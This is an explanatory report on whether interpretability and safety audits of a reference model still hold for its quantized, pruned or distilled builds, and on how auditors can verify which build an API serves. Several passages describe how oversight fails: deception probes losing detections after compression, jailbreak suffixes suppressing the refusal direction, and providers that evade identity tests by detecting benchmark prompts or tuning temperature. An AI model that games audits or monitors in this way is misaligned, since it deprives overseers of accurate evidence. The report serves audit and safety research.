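# Whether interpretability findings hold for quantized, pruned and distilled versions of a model

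## How a served model can differ from the one that was inspected

A large language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers called weights. Interpretability researchers study what those weights compute by running text through the model, recording the intermediate numbers it produces, and looking for patterns that explain or predict its output. Safety auditors use the same methods to look for things a transcript may not show, such as signs of deception. Most of this work uses a full-precision research checkpoint, in which each weight takes up 16 bits of memory. But users often talk to a copy whose weights have been rounded to 8 or 4 bits, a copy with many weights set to zero, or a smaller model trained to imitate the original.

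Developers compress models mostly to reduce the cost of running them. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) report that GPT-3's weights take up 326 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. They needed five 80-gigabyte graphics processors to run OPT-175B, an open model of the same size. After they rounded its weights to 3 bits, it ran on one processor, about three times as fast.

In this report, the reference model is the version that an audit or study inspected, and the served variant is the version that answers users. A build is a compressed copy made with a particular method, number format and settings. One reference model can have many builds.

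### What the tools read

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, a vector. A stack of layers then updates that vector. The weights stay fixed after training, while the numbers that the layers compute, the activations, are new for every input. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

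$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_{1:i}), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector that enters the layer at position $i$. Attention (Attn) brings in information from that position and earlier ones, and the MLP, a small network, processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. Each layer's input is the sum of the initial embedding and all earlier layers' outputs, so a small change to early weights affects every later layer. Most interpretability tools analyze activations rather than the weights themselves, and activations depend on all the weights that came before.

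The simplest such tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents that use tools, tests probes on the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processes recorded agent sessions. On sessions from Gemini models, the probe for falsification reached an AUC of 0.979, meaning it scored a random positive case above a random negative one about 98% of the time. Using the probe as an alarm also requires a threshold. With the threshold set for 2% false alarms on neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the falsifying sessions, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%.

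A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change what it does. They often compute it by taking the mean activation over one set of prompts and subtracting the mean over a contrasting set. Arditi and colleagues used harmful and harmless instructions as the two sets, and found a single direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models. Adding this direction made the model refuse harmless requests, and erasing it stopped the model from refusing harmful ones.

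A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to rewrite an activation vector as a longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token. Researchers interpret each feature from the texts that activate it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds distinct directions for them, so a single direction is too simple a description of refusal. Steering with any of these directions still has much the same effect. In the paper's SAE analysis, both results come from a core of refusal features shared across categories, plus others specific to a category.

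Circuit analysis, a more ambitious method, traces which components of the network pass information to which others to produce a behaviour. Arditi and colleagues give a partial example for safety, which they call preliminary. They found that adversarial suffixes, strings that an attacker appends to a request to get past a refusal, suppress the spread of the refusal direction across token positions.

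### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores weights, and sometimes activations, with fewer bits. The simplest method is round-to-nearest (RTN), which moves each weight to the closest allowed value. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, uses this version, where $b$ is the number of bits and $s$ is the step between allowed values:

$$s = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{b-1}-1}, \qquad \hat{w} = s \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right)$$

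When each row of weights is scaled by its largest absolute value, the step size at signed 4 bits is that value divided by 7. A row containing 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04 has a step of 0.1. Adding a fifth weight of 2.8 increases the step to 0.4.

| Original weight | Restored value, step 0.1 | Restored value after adding 2.8, step 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| −0.31 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| 0.12 | 0.1 | 0 |
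| 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.8 | (absent) | 2.8 |

The outlier is unchanged, but the total error of its neighbours rises from 0.07 to 0.35, and the 0.12 weight is rounded to zero. With 8 bits, the divisor would be 127 and the step about 0.022, so no weight in the row could move by more than about 0.011. This fits Frantar and colleagues' remark that plain rounding works well for 8-bit weights but fails at stronger compression.

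The same arithmetic applies to activations, which have worse outliers. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found in *LLM.int8()* that at around 6.7 billion parameters, extreme values appear in every layer of a model, about 150,000 per input sequence, but in only six dimensions of the activation vector. On a model with 13 billion parameters, ordinary 8-bit rounding with one scale per matrix raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts reference text, from 12.45 to 19.08. Giving rows and columns their own scales and keeping the outlier dimensions at 16 bits brought perplexity back to 12.45.

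For weights, the most direct remedy is to give each small group its own step. If the 2.8 is in another group, the four small weights keep their step of 0.1. *TTQ* (2026) notes that smaller groups can reduce the error, while larger ones save memory because there are fewer steps to store. Frantar and colleagues estimate the overhead at about 0.15 bits per weight for groups of 128.

GPTQ, the method of Frantar and colleagues, is designed to preserve a layer's output rather than its individual weights. It rounds the weights in sequence, adjusting the remaining ones after each step to offset the rounding error. Suppose two weights, 0.12 and 0.04, always receive the same input, so only their sum, 0.16, matters. Rounding each to the nearest 0.1, as RTN does, gives 0.1 and 0, a sum that is 0.06 too low. GPTQ would round 0.12 to 0.1, add the missing 0.02 to the second weight, and round the resulting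 0.06 to 0.1. The sum is then 0.2, which is only 0.04 too high, although the second weight is further from its original value than under RTN. GPTQ uses 128 sample texts to estimate which inputs occur together. On OPT-175B, perplexity was 8.34 at full precision, 10.54 with 4-bit RTN and 8.37 with 4-bit GPTQ.

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) found in *AWQ* that a fraction of a percent to 1% of weight channels matter far more than the rest, and that the size of the activations they multiply identifies them better than the size of the weights does. AWQ scales those weights up before rounding and scales their inputs down by the same factor. In the row with the outlier, 0.12 doubled is 0.24, which rounds to 0.4 and after halving counts as 0.2. This is still inaccurate, but closer to 0.12 than the zero that rounding gives without scaling.

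Two builds of one model can therefore both be labeled "4-bit" yet contain different weights and differ by two points of perplexity, as the OPT-175B figures show. They can also use different number formats, such as INT4, which spaces its allowed values evenly, and NF4, which spaces them unevenly.

Quantized models also differ in whether their activations are rounded. Lin and colleagues distinguish weight-only quantization, for example 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, from schemes that round both weights and activations, usually to 8 bits. Weight-only quantization still changes the activations, because rounding errors in the weights carry into the residual stream. Rounding the activations as well adds a second source of error. The labels are not always reliable. For example, *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and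 Khalili, 2025) classifies LLM.int8() as weight-only quantization, although it rounds both.

All of these methods work on a finished model. Quantization-aware training continues to update the weights with the rounding in place, so the model adapts to it. Lin and colleagues wrote in 2023 that this could not easily scale to large language models, a judgement that depends on training costs at the time. The difference matters to an auditor because RTN moves no weight by more than half a step, whereas further training has no such limit and can change behaviour in ways unrelated to rounding. Chhabra and Khalili left quantization-aware training out of their study because the fine-tuning it often needs can have unintended consequences for safety.

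### Removing weights

Pruning sets weights to zero or removes whole parts of a network. Magnitude pruning drops the weights closest to zero, so in the row above it would start with 0.04 and 0.12. That is sensible if all inputs are of similar size, and the outlier dimensions show that they are not. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed a method called Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the norm (the overall size) of the input it receives:

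$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2$$

Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the norm of its input, and removes the weights with the lowest scores. A weight of 0.12 whose input has norm 10 scores 1.2, while a weight of 0.70 whose input has norm 1 scores 0.70, so Wanda removes the larger weight first. It measures the norms on sample texts, compares only weights that feed the same output, and does not change the weights it keeps.

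Sun and colleagues removed half the weights in the linear layers of several LLaMA models and averaged accuracy over seven tasks. LLaMA-7B fell from 60.0% to 54.2% with Wanda and to 46.9% with magnitude pruning. LLaMA-2-70B barely changed with Wanda, going from 67.1% to 67.0%. Some hardware runs pruned models faster only if the zeros follow a fixed pattern, such as two in every four weights. With that pattern, LLaMA-7B pruned with Wanda fell further, to 48.5%.

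### Training a student

Rounding and pruning start from the reference model's own weights. In distillation, developers train a model with new weights (the student) to imitate another model (the teacher).

The classic form matches output probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, point out that a classifier's wrong answers carry information: a picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of passing for a garbage truck, but that chance is many times the chance of passing for a carrot. To make such differences visible to the student, they divide the classifier's raw scores $z$ by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

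$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

With invented scores of 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot, the truck gets about 0.25% at $T=1$ and the carrot about 0.005%. At $T=5$ they get 21% and 9%, which is enough for the student to learn from. In Hinton and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when it also matched a large network's probabilities. In another run, they withheld every example of the digit 3 from the student. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected a single output setting. A student can evidently learn things from its teacher that its training examples never show.

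Developers of language models also use "distillation" more loosely, to mean fine-tuning a student on text that the teacher generated. The student is then trained on the teacher's tokens without the probabilities the teacher gave to the alternatives. The best-known examples come from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports fine-tuning other companies' Qwen and Llama models for two to three epochs (passes through the data) on about 800,000 samples. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes this as transferring R1's outputs into standard backbones. One of the original models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, had already been trained as an assistant, so the behavior of the model distilled from it may come from either Llama or R1.

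### Three claims that can fail separately

The claim that an audit of the reference model "also holds" for the served variant could mean any of three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. It could mean that the two versions give the same kinds of answer to the same prompts, that they encode a concept in the same pattern of activations, or that a probe, steering vector or SAE tuned on one version works on the other.

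Duan's experiment shows that rounding a model's weights can change its internals without worsening its measured behaviour. Duan rounded Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with RTN, ran identical text through the original and the rounded copy, and analysed both with the same SAE. At 7 bits, the copy's perplexity was 5.6% better than the original's, yet 18.7% of the active features had degraded, meaning that their activity in the two versions correlated at 0.9 or less. This is a single-author preprint on two small models, and perplexity is a narrow measure of behaviour. A low correlation could also mean either that the model now represents the concept differently or that the SAE decodes the new activations poorly, and the design doesn't distinguish between the two.

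Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found no drastic internal change in 8-bit and 4-bit copies of several models. In Phi-2, for example, about 21.5% of the neurons they examined in the first layer stayed close to zero on all inputs, at every precision. But the 8-bit Phi-2 lost 17% in accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews, and the 4-bit Llama-2-7B lost 14% at detecting toxic comments. Counting silent neurons is a crude measure, since different neurons could add up to the same total, so the study does not establish that the representations were unchanged. It does show that a model can get considerably worse at a task while an internal statistic barely changes. Safety behaviour also needs a separate check, because 4-bit quantization can change what a model refuses.

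The tool can also fail even if the model's answers don't change. If rounding lowered every score from a deception probe by the same amount, the probe would still rank deceptive cases above honest ones with the same AUC, but fewer deceptive cases would cross the old threshold. This loss could be large, as *AgentDecept* suggests: moving the threshold from 2% to 1% false alarms eliminated two thirds of its probe's detections. It therefore matters whether a tool is transferred (used unchanged on the new version) or refitted (trained again on that version's activations). A refitted probe that works shows that the information is still there, but it is weak evidence that the old probe would have found it.

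The argument for treating access to a model's internals as a safety advantage is that people who can read activations may catch what behavioural tests miss, but this applies only to the version they read. Duan notes that researchers build safety audits and steering methods on features from full-precision models, and that the deployed model may no longer use those features. If a provider serves a 4-bit build and keeps it private, an auditor who holds only the reference model can test the build's behaviour but has to infer its internals from the reference model. Behavioural tests cannot replace inspecting the build, because the purpose of inspection is to find what they miss. With public weights, the auditor can make a compressed copy and run the tools on it, but the findings apply to the served variant only as far as the compression method, format and settings match.

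## Establishing which version is being served

Before reusing findings from a reference model, an auditor needs precise descriptions of the model researchers inspected and the model being served to users. "Llama, 4-bit" is not enough, since two builds with that label can contain different weights. A usable description includes at least the items in this table.

| Item to record | How a difference can change activations |
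|---|---|
| Parent checkpoint (the exact release or training snapshot) | Further training can move any weight by any amount, so every layer may change |
| Weight format, quantization method and group size | Each combination leaves different rounding errors, which carry into the residual stream |
| Sample data used for quantization | GPTQ and AWQ use it to decide which errors matter, so other texts produce other weights |
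| Activation precision | Rounding the activations adds an error that depends on the input |
| Cache precision | Later tokens draw on rounded information about earlier tokens |
| Inference software and hardware | Sums run in a different order, which shifts results slightly |
| Chat template and system prompt | The model reads different tokens, even if its weights are identical |
| Sampling settings | No effect on a fixed text, but the model writes different text and then reads it |

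While a model writes, the server caches the attention layers' intermediate results (keys and values) for earlier tokens so it doesn't have to recompute them. A provider can keep the weights at 16 bits but store this cache at 8, which is easy to overlook because a record that gives only the weight format would not show it. The chat template (the fixed text and markers that software puts around each message) also matters because researchers often read a probe at a particular token near the end of the prompt, and a new template can put a different token there.

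Software can affect a model's output because computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order in which numbers are added. In arithmetic that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, while adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. The batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes together, can change this order. *MarginGate* (2026) reports that changing the batch size alone changed between 0.32% and 0.59% of tokens in two Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, counting only positions before the two outputs had first diverged. The paper also warns that the cache could drift while the output tokens still agree. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their components, the other requests in the batch can also affect which components a token uses.

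Two runs of the same build can produce different outputs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt through the same software produced 80 different outputs, although the model always picked its most likely token. An auditor who compares a 16-bit model in one program with a 4-bit copy in another will attribute some of this noise to quantization unless they also run the 16-bit model in both programs to measure the noise.

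For some models, the low-precision weights are the original ones. OpenAI released gpt-oss in MXFP4, and Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in INT4. The 4-bit release is the natural reference model in these cases. Expanding its weights to 16 bits so that an interpretability library can load them does not recover an earlier, more precise model. The record still needs the remaining items, because a host can requantize such a model or serve it with a different cache.

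### Comparing samples of text

Records of which version is being served often depend on what the provider says. An outsider who has the reference weights can partly check this by sending prompts to the API (the interface programs use to query the model) and comparing the answers with those from a local copy.

Telling unrelated models apart this way is fairly easy. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that a method called LLMmap can distinguish 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy using eight crafted queries. Builds of one model are much harder to tell apart. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 10,000 outputs per version to separate four models from their 8-bit copies. Accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the same as guessing. Asking the model directly didn't work either, since answers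 about parameter count or quantization were right less than 5% of the time.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole sets of answers instead of classifying single ones. Their null hypothesis is that the API and the reference model produce the same distribution of completions. They score the similarity $k$ of two completions by counting the positions at which the tokens match, then compute a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

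$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(p,p')] + \mathbb{E}[k(q,q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,q)]$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are reference completions of a prompt, and $q$ and $q'$ are the API's. Suppose two reference completions match at 30% of positions on average, and so do two API completions, but a reference completion and an API completion match at 25%. The distance is then 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.10. If the API served the reference model, all three averages would be equal apart from chance, and the distance would be close to zero. To see how large the distance can get by chance alone, Gao and colleagues repeat the calculation many times with both samples drawn from the reference model.

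The test used 25 prompts from Wikipedia and an average of 10 completions per prompt, of at most 50 tokens each. With a 5% false-alarm rate, its median power (the share of trials in which it detects a real difference) was 77.4% across quantized and watermarked versions of five models. It detected the difference between 16-bit and 32-bit weights much less often.

"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests of 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, at under a dollar per audit. It flags an endpoint only if its outputs differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference, and 11 did. A flag shows that the outputs differ but doesn't identify the cause. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was as far from the reference as GPT-3.5-Turbo is, and its completions looked less varied than the original's. Different sampling settings could reduce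 variety without any change to the weights, in which case the activations on a given text would stay the same.

A pass is also ambiguous, because it does not prove that an endpoint serves 16-bit weights. Together AI was one of only two providers that disclosed an optimization that alters outputs, in its case quantization, yet all its tested endpoints passed. The disclosure may not have covered those endpoints. Percy Liang, one of the paper's authors, co-founded the company, as the paper states.

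Later results for 8-bit copies are less encouraging. When Cai and colleagues applied the MMD test to quantized versions of smaller models, its power stayed below 0.2 and was usually near 0.05, the rate at which it would flag an honest provider by chance. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that checks where the API's answer ranks among the reference model's own. That test, MMD and a third method all failed to reliably detect 8-bit copies of Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The new test did better than MMD in most of the other cases, which were 4-bit copies of three models and an 8-bit Llama-3.2-3B. The 77.4% median is therefore a poor guide to any particular build, and an 8-bit copy of a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters may well go undetected.

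### Replaying the provider's tokens

Text comparison is inefficient because a model can answer one prompt in many legitimate ways. Karvonen and colleagues remove most of that freedom by fixing the random numbers. Common inference software picks a token by adding random noise to the model's raw score for each candidate and taking the highest total. If the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, they add the same noise, and any remaining disagreement comes from the scores. The verifier feeds the provider's text through a trusted copy and computes, at each position,

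$$\delta = \max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

where $\ell_i$ is the score of token $i$, $g_i$ its noise, $T$ the temperature and $t^*$ the token that the provider returned. If the provider returned the verifier's own choice, $\delta$ is zero. If the verifier's totals are 5.00 for its choice and 4.98 for the provider's, $\delta$ is 0.02, which ordinary numerical noise explains. A value of 2 would be suspicious. Karvonen and colleagues average these values over many tokens and compare the result with values from honest setups on various processors.

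The method was tested on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million generated tokens per configuration. It separated 4-bit from 16-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, whereas the MMD test draws up to 12,500 tokens from the API. Detecting an 8-bit cache took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Subtle changes take this much text to detect because over 95% of the tokens often match the trusted model's exactly, and matching tokens provide no evidence of a difference.

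At temperature zero the noise term disappears, so anyone with an open model's weights can run the check without the provider's cooperation. At higher temperatures, without a shared seed, the verifier can measure how improbable the returned tokens are under the reference model. This method needs 5 to 10 times as many samples to detect changes such as quantization, and a dishonest provider can defeat it. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted a quantized model's temperature until the average improbability matched the reference model's, detection fell almost to chance.

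A second method requires the provider's cooperation. The provider sends a short random projection of the model's activations at each position, and the verifier compares it with the same projection from its own copy. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights. This is the most relevant of these checks for an interpretability audit because it compares activations, which probes also take as input. It does not establish that the model wrote the text, because a provider could compute valid activations for text from any source. However, the provider would have to run the correct model to do so, and would lose the savings that motivate substitution.

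An auditor using the method must also decide what counts as the same model. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, moving the unquantized weights from the vLLM inference software to Hugging Face's produced differences about as large as those from an 8-bit cache. Karvonen and colleagues excluded those runs from their main baseline and left users to decide whether such differences are acceptable noise. An auditor who widens the baseline to include them can no longer detect a quantized cache.

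Mismatches can be accidental. Karvonen and colleagues report that some vendors of Moonshot's Kimi K2 reached only 61% to 72% similarity to a reference implementation on coarse measures of how the model calls tools. At Anthropic, a bug that kept the most likely tokens from being sampled went unnoticed for weeks.

### What identity tests miss

Every test above assumes that the provider treats the auditor's requests like everyone else's. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises benchmark prompts and sends only those to the genuine model. A provider can also send a share of all requests to a cheaper substitute. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests how well such mixing can be detected. The table gives the detection power for the hardest case, in which the substitute was the previous release of the claimed Qwen model and handled 10% of the requests.

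| Where the substitute ran | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Outside provider, first prompt set | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Outside provider, second prompt set | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Developer's platform, short responses | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Developer's platform, long responses | at most 0.07 | at most 0.07 |

Other substitutes were easier to detect. With 400 requests, power was at least 0.96 in 12 of the 16 settings. But these substitutes were different models, and a quantized build of the claimed model is usually closer to it than a different release is, so these figures probably overstate how reliably compression can be detected.

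A result also goes out of date if the provider later changes the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes B3IT, which finds inputs on which even a tiny change to the model can sharply alter the output distribution, then resends those inputs to check for changes. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only output tokens, which makes regular monitoring affordable. Because B3IT only detects changes since the last measurement, it cannot establish that the endpoint matched the audited model to begin with.

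Many products also return too little text to compare. *AgentProv* (2026) points out that services for AI agents often return only a structured action, such as a tool call, and that instructions added by the provider change the wording of any text they do return. If the weights are private, outsiders have no trusted copy to run, so only the developer, or someone with its permission, can make these comparisons.

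When an open model's compression recipe is disclosed, these tests are most useful for choosing which copy to inspect. The auditor checks whether the API's outputs match a copy compressed in the stated way more closely than they match the original. If they do, the compressed copy is the better one to inspect. Matching tokens are only indirect evidence about activations. A mismatch does not show whether refusals or other safety behaviour changed, and testing that requires running the same prompts on both the API and the reference copy.

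### What EU rules require for derived versions

Versions of a model that differ technically can still count as the same model legally. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start a model's lifecycle at its large pre-training run and treat everything the provider later develops from that run as the same model. They list quantization and distillation among the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to draw. In the Commission's reading, a provider's own 4-bit build is therefore not a new model. Providers of models with systemic risk (roughly, the most capable ones) must still assess and reduce those risks throughout the lifecycle, so they cannot rely on old evidence without re-examining it.

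A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for this is a third of the original training compute, or $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations for a model trained with $3 \times 10^{24}$. Quantizing with 128 sample texts, as GPTQ does, uses far less than this, and so, probably, does fine-tuning a student on 800,000 samples, as DeepSeek did. Under this criterion, a host can therefore serve a compressed copy with altered refusals without taking on any of a model provider's duties. Compute is a reasonable proxy for new capabilities but a poor one for damage to safeguards, because rounding can cause such damage with very little compute.

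The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that one model may have many versions and applies providers' risk assessment to all versions that together make up the risk, including those in wide use. A popular compressed build would therefore be covered. Signatories test at several stages of development, so a published result may describe an earlier snapshot. Their report to the EU's AI Office must show how evaluation scores compare across versions, and each update needs a version number and a changelog. If a deliberate change materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable, the provider must finish a full reassessment before releasing the change.

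The code also defines when one model may count as "similarly safe or safer" than another that has already passed assessment. The provider must have good visibility into the assessed model, and the new one must meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- The provider foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
- The model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
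- No known difference, including in safety mitigations, could reasonably be expected to increase the risk materially.

A provider that relies on the clause must justify doing so in its report and leave a wider safety margin where measurements or information are uncertain. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the clause with a developer that shows that its Opus model is safe and applies similar mitigations to Sonnet, which it trained at the same time.

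A 4-bit copy would tend to pass the benchmark condition even if it refused fewer harmful requests, because compression usually lowers capability scores only slightly or not at all. The condition on known differences might not catch this, since a provider that has never measured refusals on the 4-bit copy knows of no difference. However, published evidence that quantization can alter refusals arguably makes the problem foreseeable, and the required safety margin applies to this condition too. None of the three conditions mentions probes or other internal tools, so a build can qualify as similarly safe even if a monitor fitted to the original no longer works on it.

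## Testing whether safety behaviour has changed

Once an auditor knows which build users are getting, the most direct check is to send that build and the reference model the same prompts and compare their replies. In safety tests, the prompts are usually harmful requests, and a judge (a person or another language model) labels whether each reply complies. However, individual labels change so easily that an auditor can mistake noise for damage or miss real damage.

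### Shift, churn and the null build

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compares three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with compressed copies of themselves. In one test, Llama-3.2-3B and a 4-bit copy made with round-to-nearest quantization received the same 400 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals. The original complied with 45.0% of them and the copy with 34.8%.

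| | 4-bit copy complied | 4-bit copy did not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Original complied | 126 | 54 |
| Original did not comply | 13 | 207 |

Let $b$ be the number of prompts on which only the original complied, $c$ the number on which only the copy did, and $n$ the total. Then

$$\text{shift} = \frac{c-b}{n} = \frac{13-54}{400} \approx -10.3 \text{ points}, \qquad \text{churn} = \frac{b+c}{n} = \frac{67}{400} \approx 16.8\%$$

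The shift is the change in the compliance rate, and the churn is the share of prompts whose label changed. To test the shift, Kaya looks only at the 67 changed labels, which split 54 to 13. If each had been equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in two million trials. Treating the two compliance rates as results from separate sets of prompts would give a chance of about one in 300, so using the same prompts for both builds makes the test far more sensitive.

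High churn is not evidence of damage. In a second test, Kaya gave the model 562 harmful requests, each with the start of a compliant reply to continue. Labels changed for 18.5% of the 4-bit Llama's replies, more than in the jailbreak test, but 52 changed in each direction, so there was no net shift.

To find out how much replies and labels would change without an important change to the model, Kaya ran the same test on 8-bit copies, called null builds, which predict text almost exactly as well as the originals. Only 35% of the 8-bit Llama's replies matched the original's token for token, and only 7% to 8% did for the two Qwen models. Between 3.0% and 10.1% of labels changed, depending on the model, but no rate moved by more than 1.2 points. The software itself added no noise, since the original weights produced identical text when Kaya ran them again. Many replies were probably close to the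 line between complying and refusing, where a tiny change in the model's scores can replace one early token and so change the rest of the reply.

In the jailbreak test, the 8-bit Llama's shift was −1.3 points, with a 95% interval from −3.8 to +1.0. This comparison makes the 4-bit copy's shift of −10.3 points much easier to interpret.

All these runs picked the most likely token at each step, whereas deployed models usually sample. When Kaya turned sampling on and gave the original Llama the same prompts twice, 18.9% of labels differed between the runs. Between a sampled run of the original and one of the 4-bit copy, 19.4% differed, so nearly all of those differences would have occurred without quantization. Kaya also cites Dutta and colleagues (2024), who found that quantization changes individual answers while overall accuracy stays flat. An interpretability finding that explains why a model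 refused one particular prompt may therefore not apply to the quantized build, which may not refuse that prompt even if its overall refusal rate is the same.

The auditor should decide how large a shift would matter before seeing the results, to avoid choosing a margin that the build happens to pass. Kaya set the margin at 5 points in either direction and called two builds equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for the shift lay inside it. With the opening supplied, the 4-bit Llama passed, with an interval from −3.0 to +3.0. Labels that Kaya assigned by hand to a smaller sample gave nearly the same estimate, +0.7, but the interval ran from −9.1 to +10.7, which is too wide to establish either a difference or equivalence. Reporting that result as "no significant change" would be falsely reassuring.

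The prompts should also be ones that were not used to develop the test, because effects picked out for being large tend to shrink when measured again. On the 200 prompts that Kaya used to develop the jailbreak test, the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B complied 10.0 points more often than the original. On 400 new prompts the rise was 3.8 points, and it was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. The drop in Llama's compliance shrank from 14.5 to 10.3 points. Kaya recorded the main tests before collecting the data for them, although in a private repository, not a public registry.

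### Two models that moved in opposite directions

The 4-bit Llama complied with harmful requests less often than the original, but it also refused 5.7 percentage points more often on 210 benign prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. It refused plainly worded safe requests about as often as the original did. Quantization seems to have made the model more likely to refuse prompts in that style without making it better at recognising harm, though this comparison was exploratory and Kaya did not correct it for multiple tests.

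Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction, and only when Kaya supplied the opening. The original continued into harmful content on 18.0% of the requests and the 4-bit copy on 24.2%, a shift of +6.2 points. On the jailbreak prompts, the shift was −2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. An auditor would have needed both tests to find both models' changes.

The size of Qwen2.5-3B's shift depends heavily on who labels the replies. The +6.2 comes from a judge model, a 4-bit Qwen2.5-14B. Kaya also labelled a sample of replies by hand, without knowing which build had written them, and estimated a shift of +19.4 points, with an interval from +6.0 to +33.4. Part of the gap comes from the 128-token limit on replies. Many replies opened like a refusal and had just started to comply when they reached it. The judge tended to label these harmless, while Kaya counted them as harmful.

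The higher estimate also rests on few labels. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs in which the judge had labelled the two builds' replies differently. In 34 of them, only the 4-bit copy's reply was harmful, and in 9, only the original's was, which accounts for about 4.4 points of the shift. The other 15 points come from a sample of 50 pairs, of which 25 represent the 393 prompts where the judge had labelled neither reply harmful. Each of those 25 pairs counts for about 16 prompts, so a few labels can change the estimate a lot. The direction of the shift is better supported than its size, because a third judge, Llama Guard, also measured a rise (11.0 points).

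### Why the particular rounding error matters

One possible explanation for these shifts is that refusal is fragile, so that any disturbance of the weights as large as 4-bit rounding would push a given model in the same direction. Kaya tested this by making copies with artificial rounding errors. If $W$ is a weight matrix and $\hat{W}$ its rounded version, the real error is $E = \hat{W} - W$, and the test copies use the weights

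$$W + aE$$

for several values of $a$. A weight of 0.12 that rounds to 0.1 has an error of −0.02. Setting $a=-1$ reverses the error and gives 0.14, while $a=\tfrac{1}{2}$ gives 0.11 and $a=2$ gives 0.08. Six further copies kept the overall size of the errors but destroyed their pattern: in three, Kaya shuffled the errors among neighbouring weights, and in the other three replaced them with random noise.

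| Error added to the weights | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Real error, reversed | +3.7 | −3.0 |
| Half the real error | −5.8 | +2.7 |
| Real error (the 4-bit build) | −10.3 | +6.2 |
| Twice the real error | −17.8 | +10.7 |
| Average of six shuffled or random errors | −1.1 | +0.4 |

The shifts grow roughly in proportion to the real rounding error and change sign when Kaya reverses it, while the shifts from shuffled and random errors average close to zero. This is good evidence that the direction of each shift depends on the pattern of the rounding error and not only on its size. The evidence is less clear for Llama than for Qwen2.5-3B. The six Llama copies with shuffled or random errors shifted by between −7.3 and +6.5 percentage points, and the three shuffled ones averaged −4.8, almost half the real shift. Some of Llama's drop may be a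 general response to disturbance, but six copies are too few to tell how much.

The copy of Llama with half the real error also shows that a perplexity check can miss a change in safety behaviour. Its perplexity on reference text was only about 0.5% higher than the original's, but its compliance rate on jailbreak prompts was 5.8 percentage points lower.

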